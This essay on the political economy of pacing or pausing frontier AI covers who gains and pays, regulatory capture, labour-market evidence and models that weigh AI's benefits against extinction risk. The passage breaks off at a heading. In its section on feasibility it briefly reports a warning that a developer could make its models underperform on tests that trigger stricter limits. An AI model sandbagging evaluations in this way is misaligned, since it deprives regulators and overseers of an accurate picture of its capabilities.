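# The political economy of speeding up or slowing down AI: who gains, who pays, and which measures could pass

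## What sets the pace of AI, and why does it matter who gains?

The pace of AI development is the rate at which AI systems gain new abilities and come into use. It depends partly on scientific discovery and partly on decisions about how many chips factories produce, where companies may build data centres, how much computing power they devote to training new models, and what they must show before they sell one. Acceleration is anything that makes AI capabilities or their use advance faster than they otherwise would, whether a government or a private company does it. Deceleration is anything that makes them advance more slowly.

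Most of the dispute over AI's pace concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace complained that even people who feared such systems had for years given little thought to slowing them down. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading developer, was asking for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Whether such a request becomes policy depends on who would gain, who would lose, and which of them can act together. These questions belong to political economy, the study of how economic interests and political power shape each other.

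### Five places to speed AI up or slow it down

Very few factories can make the chips that frontier models need. The specialised memory and the machines that print the circuits also come from a handful of suppliers (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The chips go into data centres, which need permits from local authorities and a great deal of electricity from utilities and grid operators. The industry uses the word "compute" for chips, data centres and electricity together. A company uses its compute to run experiments and train a model. It then releases the model as a paid service or publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Adoption comes last, when hospitals, law firms, schools and households decide what to use the model for.

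| Stage | Who controls it | A measure that speeds it up | A measure that slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip designers and factories; governments that license exports | Subsidies for new chip factories | Export controls on chips or chipmaking machines |
| Power and data centres | Utilities, grid operators, permitting authorities | Faster permits and grid connections | A moratorium on new data centres |
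| Research and training | AI companies; lawmakers who could limit them | Public funding for AI research | A cap on the compute that goes into new models |
| Release | AI companies; regulators where the law gives them a say | Publishing a model's weights | A compulsory risk assessment before sale |
| Adoption | Employers, professions, public agencies, consumers | Government purchases of AI tools | Licensing rules that reserve tasks for people |

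Control is much tighter at the top of the table than at the bottom. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. A government that waits until after release therefore has far more machines to monitor. But limits on hardware become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. The estimates Barnett collects range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction each year. Even at the low end, developers could, after two years, stay within a fixed cap on training compute while training a model that would have needed nine times the cap when it took effect.

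Slowing one stage can also speed up another. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that frontier companies be required to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. That would leave about 5% for making models more capable. The frontier would advance more slowly, while customers would have more of today's AI to use, presumably at a lower price. Businesses that buy AI services might welcome such a rule, but investors who have bet on the next model might not.

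The effect of a measure depends on where it applies as well as which stage it targets. Export controls slow the country that cannot buy the chips and may leave the seller's own AI industry untouched. Amodei has backed them for that reason. Semafor reported in January 2026 that an earlier Amodei essay included chip controls on China among the steps democracies should take to outpace autocracies while still being careful.

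### Pacing, pausing, banning and regulating

The AI Futures Project's compute rule could slow AI development or halt it, depending on the share of compute that must go to customers. At 70%, companies can still train new models, but with fewer resources. This is pacing, which means slowing the growth of frontier capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. At 100%, training stops. This is a pause, a temporary halt to developing more capable models, and the forecasters treat it as a stopgap until regulators have something better in place. A permanent ban would keep the share at 100%, with no date or condition for lowering it.

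Ordinary safety rules differ from speed limits, even though they can also cause delays. Leicht argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that a person can want strict safety standards and no speed limit, or a speed limit and few standards. A company that meets a safety standard in a week may carry on at once, but under a speed limit it would still have to wait. Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes both kinds of measure. The safety rules cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like that of employees. The outline also includes speed limits on AI that improves itself and a general power to pace the frontier.

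Safety rules and measures to slow AI overlap. Grace's 2022 definition of slowing AI includes any demand for proof of safety before a particular development goes ahead, since such a demand implies slower progress. Leicht also counts "safety gates" as a type of pacing, along with limits on inputs and limits on speed. The AI Futures Project would eventually like regulators to set a maximum risk for each company, with an illustrative figure of 1% existential risk per month. That is a safety standard in form, but it would slow a company close to the limit.

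How much a pause differs from a ban depends on whether the pause would end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the danger of never restarting is low, because people are unlikely to forget a technology they value. This is an intuition from a list of quick notes, and it leaves out the agencies and firms that might come to depend on the halt. Leicht worries instead that developers would resume from a worse position. Barnett's analysis suggests that a pause of more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict some research as well as hardware, since better algorithms would otherwise undo the limit on compute.

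### Who pays, and who can do something about it

Economists use the word "incidence" for who ends up with the gains or costs of a change, regardless of who receives or pays them first. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the American north-west to logging, to protect the northern spotted owl. The timber company Weyerhaeuser also had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres. But the closures drove up the price buyers paid for lumber, and the company's quarterly profit rose 81% from a year earlier, to $86.6 million, according to press reports that the economist Bruce Yandle cites in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. A limit on new data centres could in principle benefit companies that already own many of them in the same way, depending on how the limit treats existing capacity and how badly customers want more.

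People who lose from a change in the pace of AI may not organize to oppose it. In the classic account of this problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that people with a shared interest often fail to pursue it, even if all of them would gain, because each can enjoy the result without having helped to bring it about. Small groups with large stakes (concentrated interests) can overcome this, but when small stakes are spread over many people (diffuse interests), they usually cannot.

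Suppose a policy costs 100 million people $20 each and earns five firms $200 million each. The public loses $2 billion, the firms gain $1 billion, and society as a whole is $1 billion worse off. A self-interested person or firm will spend money on lobbying only if

*change in the odds of winning × own stake > amount spent.*

Giving $1 to the campaign against the policy is worthwhile for a citizen only if it shifts the odds by more than 5 percentage points, since $1 is 5% of $20. A firm thinking of spending $10 million in favour faces the same threshold, because $10 million is 5% of $200 million. But $10 million might well shift the odds in a legislature by 5 points, and one dollar never will. So the firms lobby, the citizens don't, and the policy passes. As Olson expected of small groups, even the firms will probably do less than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores the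 four-fifths of the benefit that goes to the others.

The likely result changes if, all else being equal, ten million of the losers already belong to an association they joined for another reason, such as cheap insurance. Their combined stake is $200 million, the same as one firm's, and the association can put $1 per member into a $10 million campaign without asking anyone to volunteer. It therefore passes the same test as the firm. The five firms still have more at stake, but they would probably face a contest instead of winning easily.

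Olson called this the by-product theory of lobbying. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits, and their dues then paid for political influence. The theory has limits. Olson noted that leaders of such bodies can spend the money on aims their members do not share, and many groups have no such body. In a later summary, *Collective action*, Olson (2008) observed that no major country has an organisation that includes most consumers and works mainly for them. Living close together can partly make up for the lack of an association. Some residents near proposed data centres have won local moratoria. Such residents are few, each has a lot to lose, and they can easily meet in person.

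### Rules that suit the industry

According to ProMarket (2021), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler built on Olson's point about compact groups and concluded that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and shape it for their own benefit. This idea is known as regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's 1971 article never used the phrase.

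Stigler argues in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries want protection from newcomers most. Quotas on imported oil cost the American public about $5 billion a year, and Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. Oil refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. The extra income that existing firms earn from limited competition is one form of what economists call rent.

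Stigler's best evidence concerns a new technology and the incumbents it threatened. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where trucks posed little threat to railways because rail hauls were long. They were also looser where roads were better, which fits a public interest in protecting roads. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and a quarter of that on six-wheel trucks. Stigler's other test, on the licensing of professions, gave weaker results, with more than half of the estimated effects not statistically significant. An essay in ProMarket marking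 the article's fiftieth anniversary rightly argues that Stigler overclaims.

The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version is more useful for AI. As Conversable Economist (2022) summarises it, a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. For example, proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it far more easily than small ones. So when a leading AI developer asks for regulation, the rule may both reduce danger and keep out competitors, and each possibility needs checking. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow.

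Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how people with moral motives and people with commercial ones come to support the same law. Baptists campaigned to close bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the closures because they removed the competition for a day. Yandle, who had spent time reviewing federal regulations, argued that such pairings explain many rules that look needlessly expensive. The moral group justifies the law to the public, while the commercial group helps fund the political effort behind it.

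Baptists and bootleggers disagree over details. Bootleggers wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not a ban on drinking it. Similarly, someone who fears an AI catastrophe would want a limit on training to restrict the leading company most, while that company would prefer a limit that exempts its existing models. A similar coalition can form in favor of speeding up AI, for example between patients hoping for cures and firms that sell chips. The presence of bootleggers in a coalition does not show that the Baptists are wrong. The theory also gives ordinary voters little role. Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* notes that they are absent from the 1983 article.

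### What makes a measure feasible

A measure is feasible if those able to block it would let it pass and those it binds would then obey it. A veto point is anyone who can stop a policy by refusing it, such as a president whose veto the legislature cannot override. A measure is desirable if it would do more good than harm, which is a separate question, though the two are easily confused. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but the reasons he then gives bear mainly on desirability. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disputes these reasons on grounds of desirability and wants AI research paused as soon as possible to gain time for a deal with China.

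People and companies may evade a rule after it passes. American regulators required catalytic converters to cut pollution from cars, but the converters worked only with unleaded petrol, which cost more. Drivers who wanted to save money used leaded petrol, which ruined the converters. By Yandle's account, the air ended up dirtier than it would have been with a slight change to engines. Leicht expects companies to find ways around limits on compute as well, and the AI Futures Project warns that a developer could make its models underperform on the tests that trigger stricter limits.

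Regulators have their own reasons to choose simple rules, which are easier to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. However, the AI Futures Project concedes that one such rule for AI, a fixed compute share that auditors can check, would slow progress most at fairly low levels of capability, when extra time is least valuable. The limit on risk that it prefers would act later and more precisely, but it would depend on assessors, whom companies would press to soften their judgements.

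The feasibility of slowing AI also changes over time. Barnett expects both the technical and political obstacles to restraint to grow if governments do nothing, as chips spread to places no one tracks, economies come to rely on AI, and the companies gain money to lobby with. Leicht thinks alarm will make restraint more feasible. If incidents frighten politicians before anyone has worked out a careful way to slow AI, Leicht expects them to use a blunt one, such as shutting down a laboratory or two.

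## Who gains and who pays as AI speeds up?

Anthropic took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, about twelve times as much as in the same months of 2025, but still made an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports these figures from the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the previous quarter, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute rented on short contracts, which costs far more than compute under long ones. Much of what customers paid for AI therefore went to the owners of chips and data centres.

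### Owners, lenders and staff

AI companies earn money from AI, but it is less clear that faster progress makes their owners richer. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for tokens, the small chunks of text and other data that its models process. Better models bring in more of this business. But rivals' models improve too, and price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. Before share-based pay and some charitable charges, its profit margin fell from 19% to 15%, although the profit in dollars rose slightly. Owners gain most when their company speeds up alone, because when competitors speed up too, more of the gain passes to customers and suppliers.

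Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of it came from convertible notes, a form of debt that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. The noteholders gained the same amount on paper.

Investors who arrive later are less certain to gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI companies finance their spending largely with outside investment, which depends on investors' expectations. Someone who buys shares at a price that already reflects years of expected rapid growth will lose money if growth is good but slower than expected. Many people bear this risk without having chosen it, because their pension funds own shares in large technology companies.

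AI developers have promised suppliers of compute enormous sums. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. That total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Chip designers, factories and data-centre owners will receive this income in the future, but they must first pay to build what they have sold. The premium for short-term compute is probably partly economic rent, since capacity is scarce and newcomers need years to add more. The rest compensates the owner for the risk that the customer will leave.

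If Anthropic left its suppliers, their contracts would determine who loses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, pieces together several of these contracts from other companies' filings. A company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If Anthropic's payments stopped, Broadcom's shareholders could lose more than the lenders. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on ninety days' notice. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has a twenty-year lease for a campus in Kentucky. A newsletter is a weaker source than a prospectus, and its totals may need correcting, but a slowdown would clearly not hurt these three suppliers equally.

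Staff at AI companies gain through their pay, part of which comes as shares. Anthropic recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' gifts to charity, which is some indication of how much its staff have to give away. Demand for these staff has grown quickly, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that the research labour going into AI roughly triples every year. Faster progress could eventually reduce this demand. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude, the company's AI model, made them four times as productive, though Cunningham and colleagues think the estimate is very likely too high. If models could do research as well and as cheaply as people, a company would need fewer researchers, and its researchers might then depend more on their shares than on their skills.

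### Workers with jobs and workers without them

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million if such jobs had kept growing as they did between 2005 and 2019. This estimate comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise the report in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers had mostly hired fewer people rather than laid people off.

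AI may explain only part of the missing 1.5 million. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic's huge hiring wave as possible causes. The number also depends on the trend line, since office jobs might have grown more slowly after 2019 even without ChatGPT. The report's evidence on newcomers is a little more specific. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while across the whole economy it hardly changed.

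*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records for between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

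Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign in these records that AI is destroying jobs across the economy. Employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before.

AI's effect on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Anthropic sorts requests to Claude into those that hand over a task and those that ask for help with one, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations on both measures. Young people's employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing over tasks. For workers aged 41 to 49, employment growth was about 2.4 points higher in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on asking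 for help. One possible explanation is that new employees mainly offer what they learned from textbooks and manuals, which a language model has also learned. Experienced workers also know things that nobody wrote down, and AI may make that knowledge more useful.

The evidence that AI has reduced young people's employment is weakest on education, because exposed occupations employ more graduates, whose prospects may have worsened for other reasons. In the main comparison by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment grew about 18 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. The difference shrank to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. But adjusting for education might hide real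 damage if AI harms young workers by doing what graduates learn to do. Interest rates are also a less convincing explanation because the gap kept widening long after they had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the recent fall among young workers with what happened to them around earlier recessions. Similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, as Meng and Chen (2026) note in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* They also cite Danish research showing that the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI. Both findings weaken the case that AI is the main cause. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but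 the size of the effect could be well below 19%.

Several studies have found no clear effect on employment. In one survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three, which together imply that their firms would need roughly 0.6% less labour.

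Such null results offer limited reassurance, because AI use has been too light for even a large effect per hour of use to stand out. American workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen estimate that if employers turned all the saved time into lower employment, every 100 hours of work with AI would reduce employment by about 36 hours. When they re-estimated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale that had found no clear decline, they could not rule out a reduction of up to 39 hours, so the data were consistent with both no effect and full conversion. The exact limit is uncertain, since Meng and Chen made several choices after they knew the results and assumed the same response in every occupation. Even so, they show that a study can find no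 effect because it lacks the precision to detect one.

The hours workers report saving also suggest an upper limit on how much of the shortfall in white-collar jobs AI can explain. The missing jobs amount to about 4.5% of the expected total, more than twice the share of hours that workers think AI saves them. AI could still account for the whole gap if office workers save much more time than average, or if employers use AI systems that run without a worker operating them, which a survey of workers' hours would miss.

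Workers without degrees may be enjoying their best job market in years, according to another Burning Glass analysis that Guastella (2026) discusses in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?* The gap between their unemployment rate and that of graduates has shrunk. This is weak evidence that AI has helped manual workers, because the gap would also shrink if graduates did worse and nobody else did better.

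### Wages, profits and the labour share

When a firm needs fewer people, either its owners or its customers get the saving. Economists track this split using the labour share, the part of national income that goes to employees in pay and benefits. Take a firm with $10 million of income, of which $6 million goes to staff. If AI lets it employ fewer junior staff, saving $300,000, and its prices stay the same, its owners keep the saving and its labour share falls from 60% to 57%, though nobody has taken a pay cut. If competition forces it to pass the full $300,000 on to customers through lower prices, its labour share falls only to about 59%.

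Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the first half of this pattern. Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen behind, but base pay has not adjusted in the same way. Their payroll records cannot show whether owners or customers received the savings. National figures on the labour share are also inconclusive, because the American share had been drifting down since about 2000, long before generative AI, and it also moves with recessions and booms. If AI were shifting income to owners, we would expect the share to fall further during an AI boom, but such a fall could have other causes.

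### Users of AI and buyers of other electronics

Consumers gain when a service is worth more to them than it costs, a difference called consumer surplus. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot but would want $50 to give it up for that month has a surplus of $30, none of which appears in the company's revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe online experiments in which a team of economists measured how much money people would accept to go without chatbots. The team estimated that the surplus substantially exceeds AI companies' revenue. If so, the largest gain from AI so far may have gone to its users, who are also the hardest group to organise.

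AI clearly caused this gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which would make the estimate too high. The experiments also measured the value of having today's chatbots, whereas the case for acceleration depends on how much people would value getting the next ones sooner. A person who uses a chatbot mainly to write emails may gain little from a model that can prove theorems, unless other people use it to develop something that person needs, such as a drug.

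AI can make phones and computers more expensive, even for people who don't use it. These devices contain memory chips, and the few companies that make most of the world's memory also supply AI data centres. A new memory factory takes years to build, so when data centres order more, phone makers must pay more for memory or build fewer phones. Cheap phones are likely to be affected most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost and their buyers are less able to afford higher prices. Memory prices also change for other reasons, and the industry had booms and slumps long before AI. Prices should ease as manufacturers add capacity, unless AI companies' orders grow just as fast. Household electricity bills may rise for a similar reason where data centres compete for power.

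### Countries inside and outside the supply chain

Countries that supply the AI industry gain through exports, wages and taxes. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, South Korea makes much of its memory, and the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. These countries would also lose more than most if orders fell. The United States has the leading AI companies, so it receives much of the profit and bears much of the investment risk.

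A country with no part in the supply chain can still benefit from cheap AI services, especially where doctors, teachers or programmers are scarce. But the profits and most of the tax revenue go abroad. Countries that sell office services to foreign companies, such as the Philippines with its call centres, could lose export income if those companies use AI instead. It is much less clear how large these losses will be than where the chip revenue goes. Cunningham and colleagues are also concerned that, if progress accelerated sharply, a small technical lead might give one company or state a very large power advantage. This is a prediction, and no one has yet observed it.

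### Why the same change costs more when it comes faster

Two economies could end up using AI in the same way but suffer very different losses if one gets there in five years and the other in ten. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that losses from the transition rise with its speed. People need time to retrain and move, and governments need time to change laws.

In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations may need new jobs over the next decade. The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects the demand for labour. Only about one worker in seven could move to a new job with little or no retraining, and about 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. These model projections differ from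 the payroll evidence in placing more than 70% of the declining employment in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport, rather than among young graduates.

Suppose colleges and employers can together retrain and place 1.2 million people a year. If 11 million workers lose their old jobs evenly over ten years, 1.1 million need a place each year and no queue forms. If the same number lose them over five years, 2.2 million need a place each year and the queue grows by a million a year. By the end of the fifth year, 5 million people are waiting, and the queue takes more than four more years to clear. Altogether, the 11 million workers spend about 23 million years out of work, or roughly two years each on average. At $40,000 a year in lost earnings, the faster transition costs them more than $900 billion.

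That example leaves out the benefits of getting AI sooner, which could be larger than $900 billion. It also holds the number of training places fixed, though a government that saw the change coming might add more. But employers and customers would gain from getting AI five years earlier, while displaced workers would bear the losses as they waited for training places.

A slower transition lets an occupation shrink more through retirement and less through layoffs. Imagine an occupation with 100,000 workers, 4% of whom leave each year, that AI will eventually reduce to 70,000. If employers stop hiring, it will reach that size in a little under nine years without any layoffs. If it has to shrink within three years, only about 11,500 workers will have left on their own, and employers will have to dismiss another 18,500. The slower transition protects people who already have jobs, but those who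 would have applied for the vacancies lose that chance. The fall in hiring that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found looks like this slower adjustment. Faster AI could extend the losses to experienced workers, who have so far escaped them.

Cunningham and colleagues cite the China shock as a historical case. This was the surge in Chinese exports to the United States, particularly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. American consumers got cheaper goods, but factories closed in places that competed with the imports, and employment in some of those places stayed low for a decade or more. They give the comparison one sentence, which attributes to "some economists" the view that speed made the shock more costly. The effect of speed is hard to separate from that of size, since the imports were both large and sudden. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Factory closures hit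 particular towns, whereas office work is more spread out, and a laid-off office worker in a large city may have more employers to try. But trade hit a limited range of industries, and AI could affect many at once.

The change could also become much faster. Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration as AI systems do more of the research. For progress to keep accelerating without more human researchers or training compute, each additional point on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since February 2025 is 9% at most, though they think the figure is rising. They expect any such acceleration to come first in work where a computer can check the result, such as software and mathematics, so programmers might have far less time to adapt than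 nurses.

Public institutions face the same problem as workers. A legislature that takes two years to pass an AI law may regulate models that nobody uses any more. Cunningham and colleagues also worry that political elites could use a temporary rise in their power to capture institutions before others can respond. Both dangers depend partly on how fast AI advances, not only on how capable it eventually becomes.

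### Why slowing down would not put everything back

A cap on training new models would leave today's models in use, and employers could continue to give them tasks that once went to junior staff. Under the AI Futures Project's compute rule, those models might even spread faster. A policy that slows frontier AI could therefore do little for people entering work unless it also slowed adoption or gave employers some other reason to hire. It also would not restore the experience lost by someone who looked for a first office job in 2024 and took different work. Employers could later have fewer people to replace senior staff who retire.

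Investors would feel a slowdown much sooner than workers. Share prices could fall on the day a government announced it, and borrowers would still owe money for chips and buildings they had ordered because they expected growth. But a company with a leading model and plenty of compute might earn more if the law held its rivals back, much as Weyerhaeuser did under the logging restrictions. Consumers would keep the models they have and would mainly miss out on improvements, which could include earlier medical treatments. A limit on data centres would ease pressure on phone prices if it reduced orders for memory, but a limit on training alone might not reduce those orders.

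The groups also differ in their ability to influence the pace of AI. AI and chip companies are the kind of group Olson expected to organise easily, and some experienced workers have unions or professional bodies. A 23-year-old who gets no job offer has no colleagues to organise with and usually cannot tell whether AI was part of the reason.

| Group | Gain from faster AI | Cost or risk | How certain | How organised |
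|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners of AI companies | Higher revenue and company value | Heavy spending, price competition, long commitments | High for revenue; lower for lasting profit | Very well |
| Owners of chip firms and data centres | Large orders; high prices while capacity is short | Unused capacity if demand slows | High for orders | Very well |
| Lenders and other investors | Interest and rising share prices | Losses if growth disappoints | High that they are exposed; low on the outcome | Large lenders well, small savers poorly |
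| AI staff | High demand and valuable shares | AI may later do their research | High for current gains; low for later losses | Informally, within a few companies |
| Workers whom AI assists | Higher productivity; growing employment for some older workers | Pressure to learn new skills quickly | Moderate | Well in some professions |
| Workers whose tasks AI does | Little direct gain, except as consumers | Job loss and retraining | Low for losses so far; higher risk if change speeds up | Well only where unions are strong |
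| People entering work | New kinds of jobs, perhaps | Fewer first jobs in exposed occupations | Good evidence of a fall; moderate that AI caused part of it | Hardly at all |
| Consumers | Useful services worth more than they cost | Their share of any wider disruption | High that they gain; moderate on how much | Hardly at all |
| Buyers of other electronics | Better AI features in their devices | Dearer memory, phones and computers | Clear mechanism; the size varies with supply | Manufacturers well, buyers hardly at all |
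| Countries in the supply chain | Exports, wages, taxes and influence | Dependence on continued orders | High for exports | Well, through their governments |
| Countries outside it | Access to cheap services | Lost service exports; less power | Low | Poorly, unless they act together |

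## What would delay cost, what would it buy, and for whom?

So far AI's gains and losses have been mainly in money and jobs. Far more would be at stake if AI could make everyone many times richer and cure most diseases, but might also cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss. Several economists and philosophers have modelled how to weigh those benefits against that risk. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into their models, so the results can't settle how fast a government should go, but they show which disagreements would change the answer.

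### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long society should run a hypothetical AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. That 1% is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the gains.

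Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI carries a 1% chance of losing that value, an expected loss equal to 6% of consumption. The gain is 10%, so on these numbers society should start using AI.

The balance shifts as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, which means that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, then rises by 0.1 for every year of 10% growth. After 40 years it has gone from six to ten. Another year of AI now costs 1% of ten, or 10%, which is exactly what it brings, so society should stop. If *g* is the growth rate, *d* the hazard and *v* the starting value of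 a year of life, the best running time is

*T = 1/d − v/g = 1/0.01 − 6/0.10 = 40 years.*

Jones reports the same figure. By the end, consumption would be 55 times as high, but reaching that level would have carried a 33% risk of human extinction.

With a hazard of 2%, the formula gives minus ten years, which means society should never start. Jones calls both hazards "completely made up", and nobody can estimate the real one precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. Two people who differ only on whether the hazard is 1% or 2% could therefore disagree about whether to build AI at all.

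Logarithmic utility is also unusually tolerant of risk. Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster than that as people get richer. They measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. At a hazard of 1%, Jones's results are:

| Risk aversion | Best running time | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
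|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The key assumption is that switching the AI off ends the danger. If companies kept running dangerous models, or someone had copied the weights, stopping after 4.5 years would not hold the total risk at 4%, and starting would be a bigger gamble than the formula implies. Jones also leaves out safety research, which could make it worth waiting before switching the AI on. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds that option. An August 2025 correction to the extension fixed a coding error and showed that, for some parameter values, the best choice does include a pause.

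### Higher incomes and longer lives

With risk aversion of 2, well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0 and an average American life today is 6, even infinite wealth would bring a person only to 7, so a gamble on infinite wealth would be worth taking only if the chance of extinction were below one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver about half of that improvement anyway, which lowers Jones's limit on acceptable extinction risk to 7.1%.

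Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They find that someone deciding for all humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer to do without the technology if the risk could not be cut to zero. That preference depends on the ceiling, because without one the gains from explosive growth could outweigh the risk of extinction. The willingness to pay for safety would remain high even then.

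Growiec and Prettner's argument supports spending on safety research more directly than it supports slowing AI down. If more money could make AI safe by next year, delay would be unnecessary. Delay helps when the research takes time however much money it gets, for example because researchers must study one generation of models before they can make the next one safe.

In Jones's model, longer lives justify accepting a much higher risk from AI than faster growth alone does. A second version of the model treats the danger as a single gamble at the moment society adopts AI. With risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9% if AI only raises growth to 10% a year, but 29% if it also halves the death rate, so that people live to 200 on average. With risk aversion of 3, the limit rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. This is because a lower chance of dying from disease directly offsets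 a chance of dying from AI, whereas extra income helps less and less.

For anyone who accepts the ceiling, the case for taking serious risks depends much more on medicine than on growth. It also depends on the dangerous kind of AI producing cures that safer methods would not. If narrower AI systems could find most of those cures, people could live longer without society taking those risks.

### The deaths that happen during a delay

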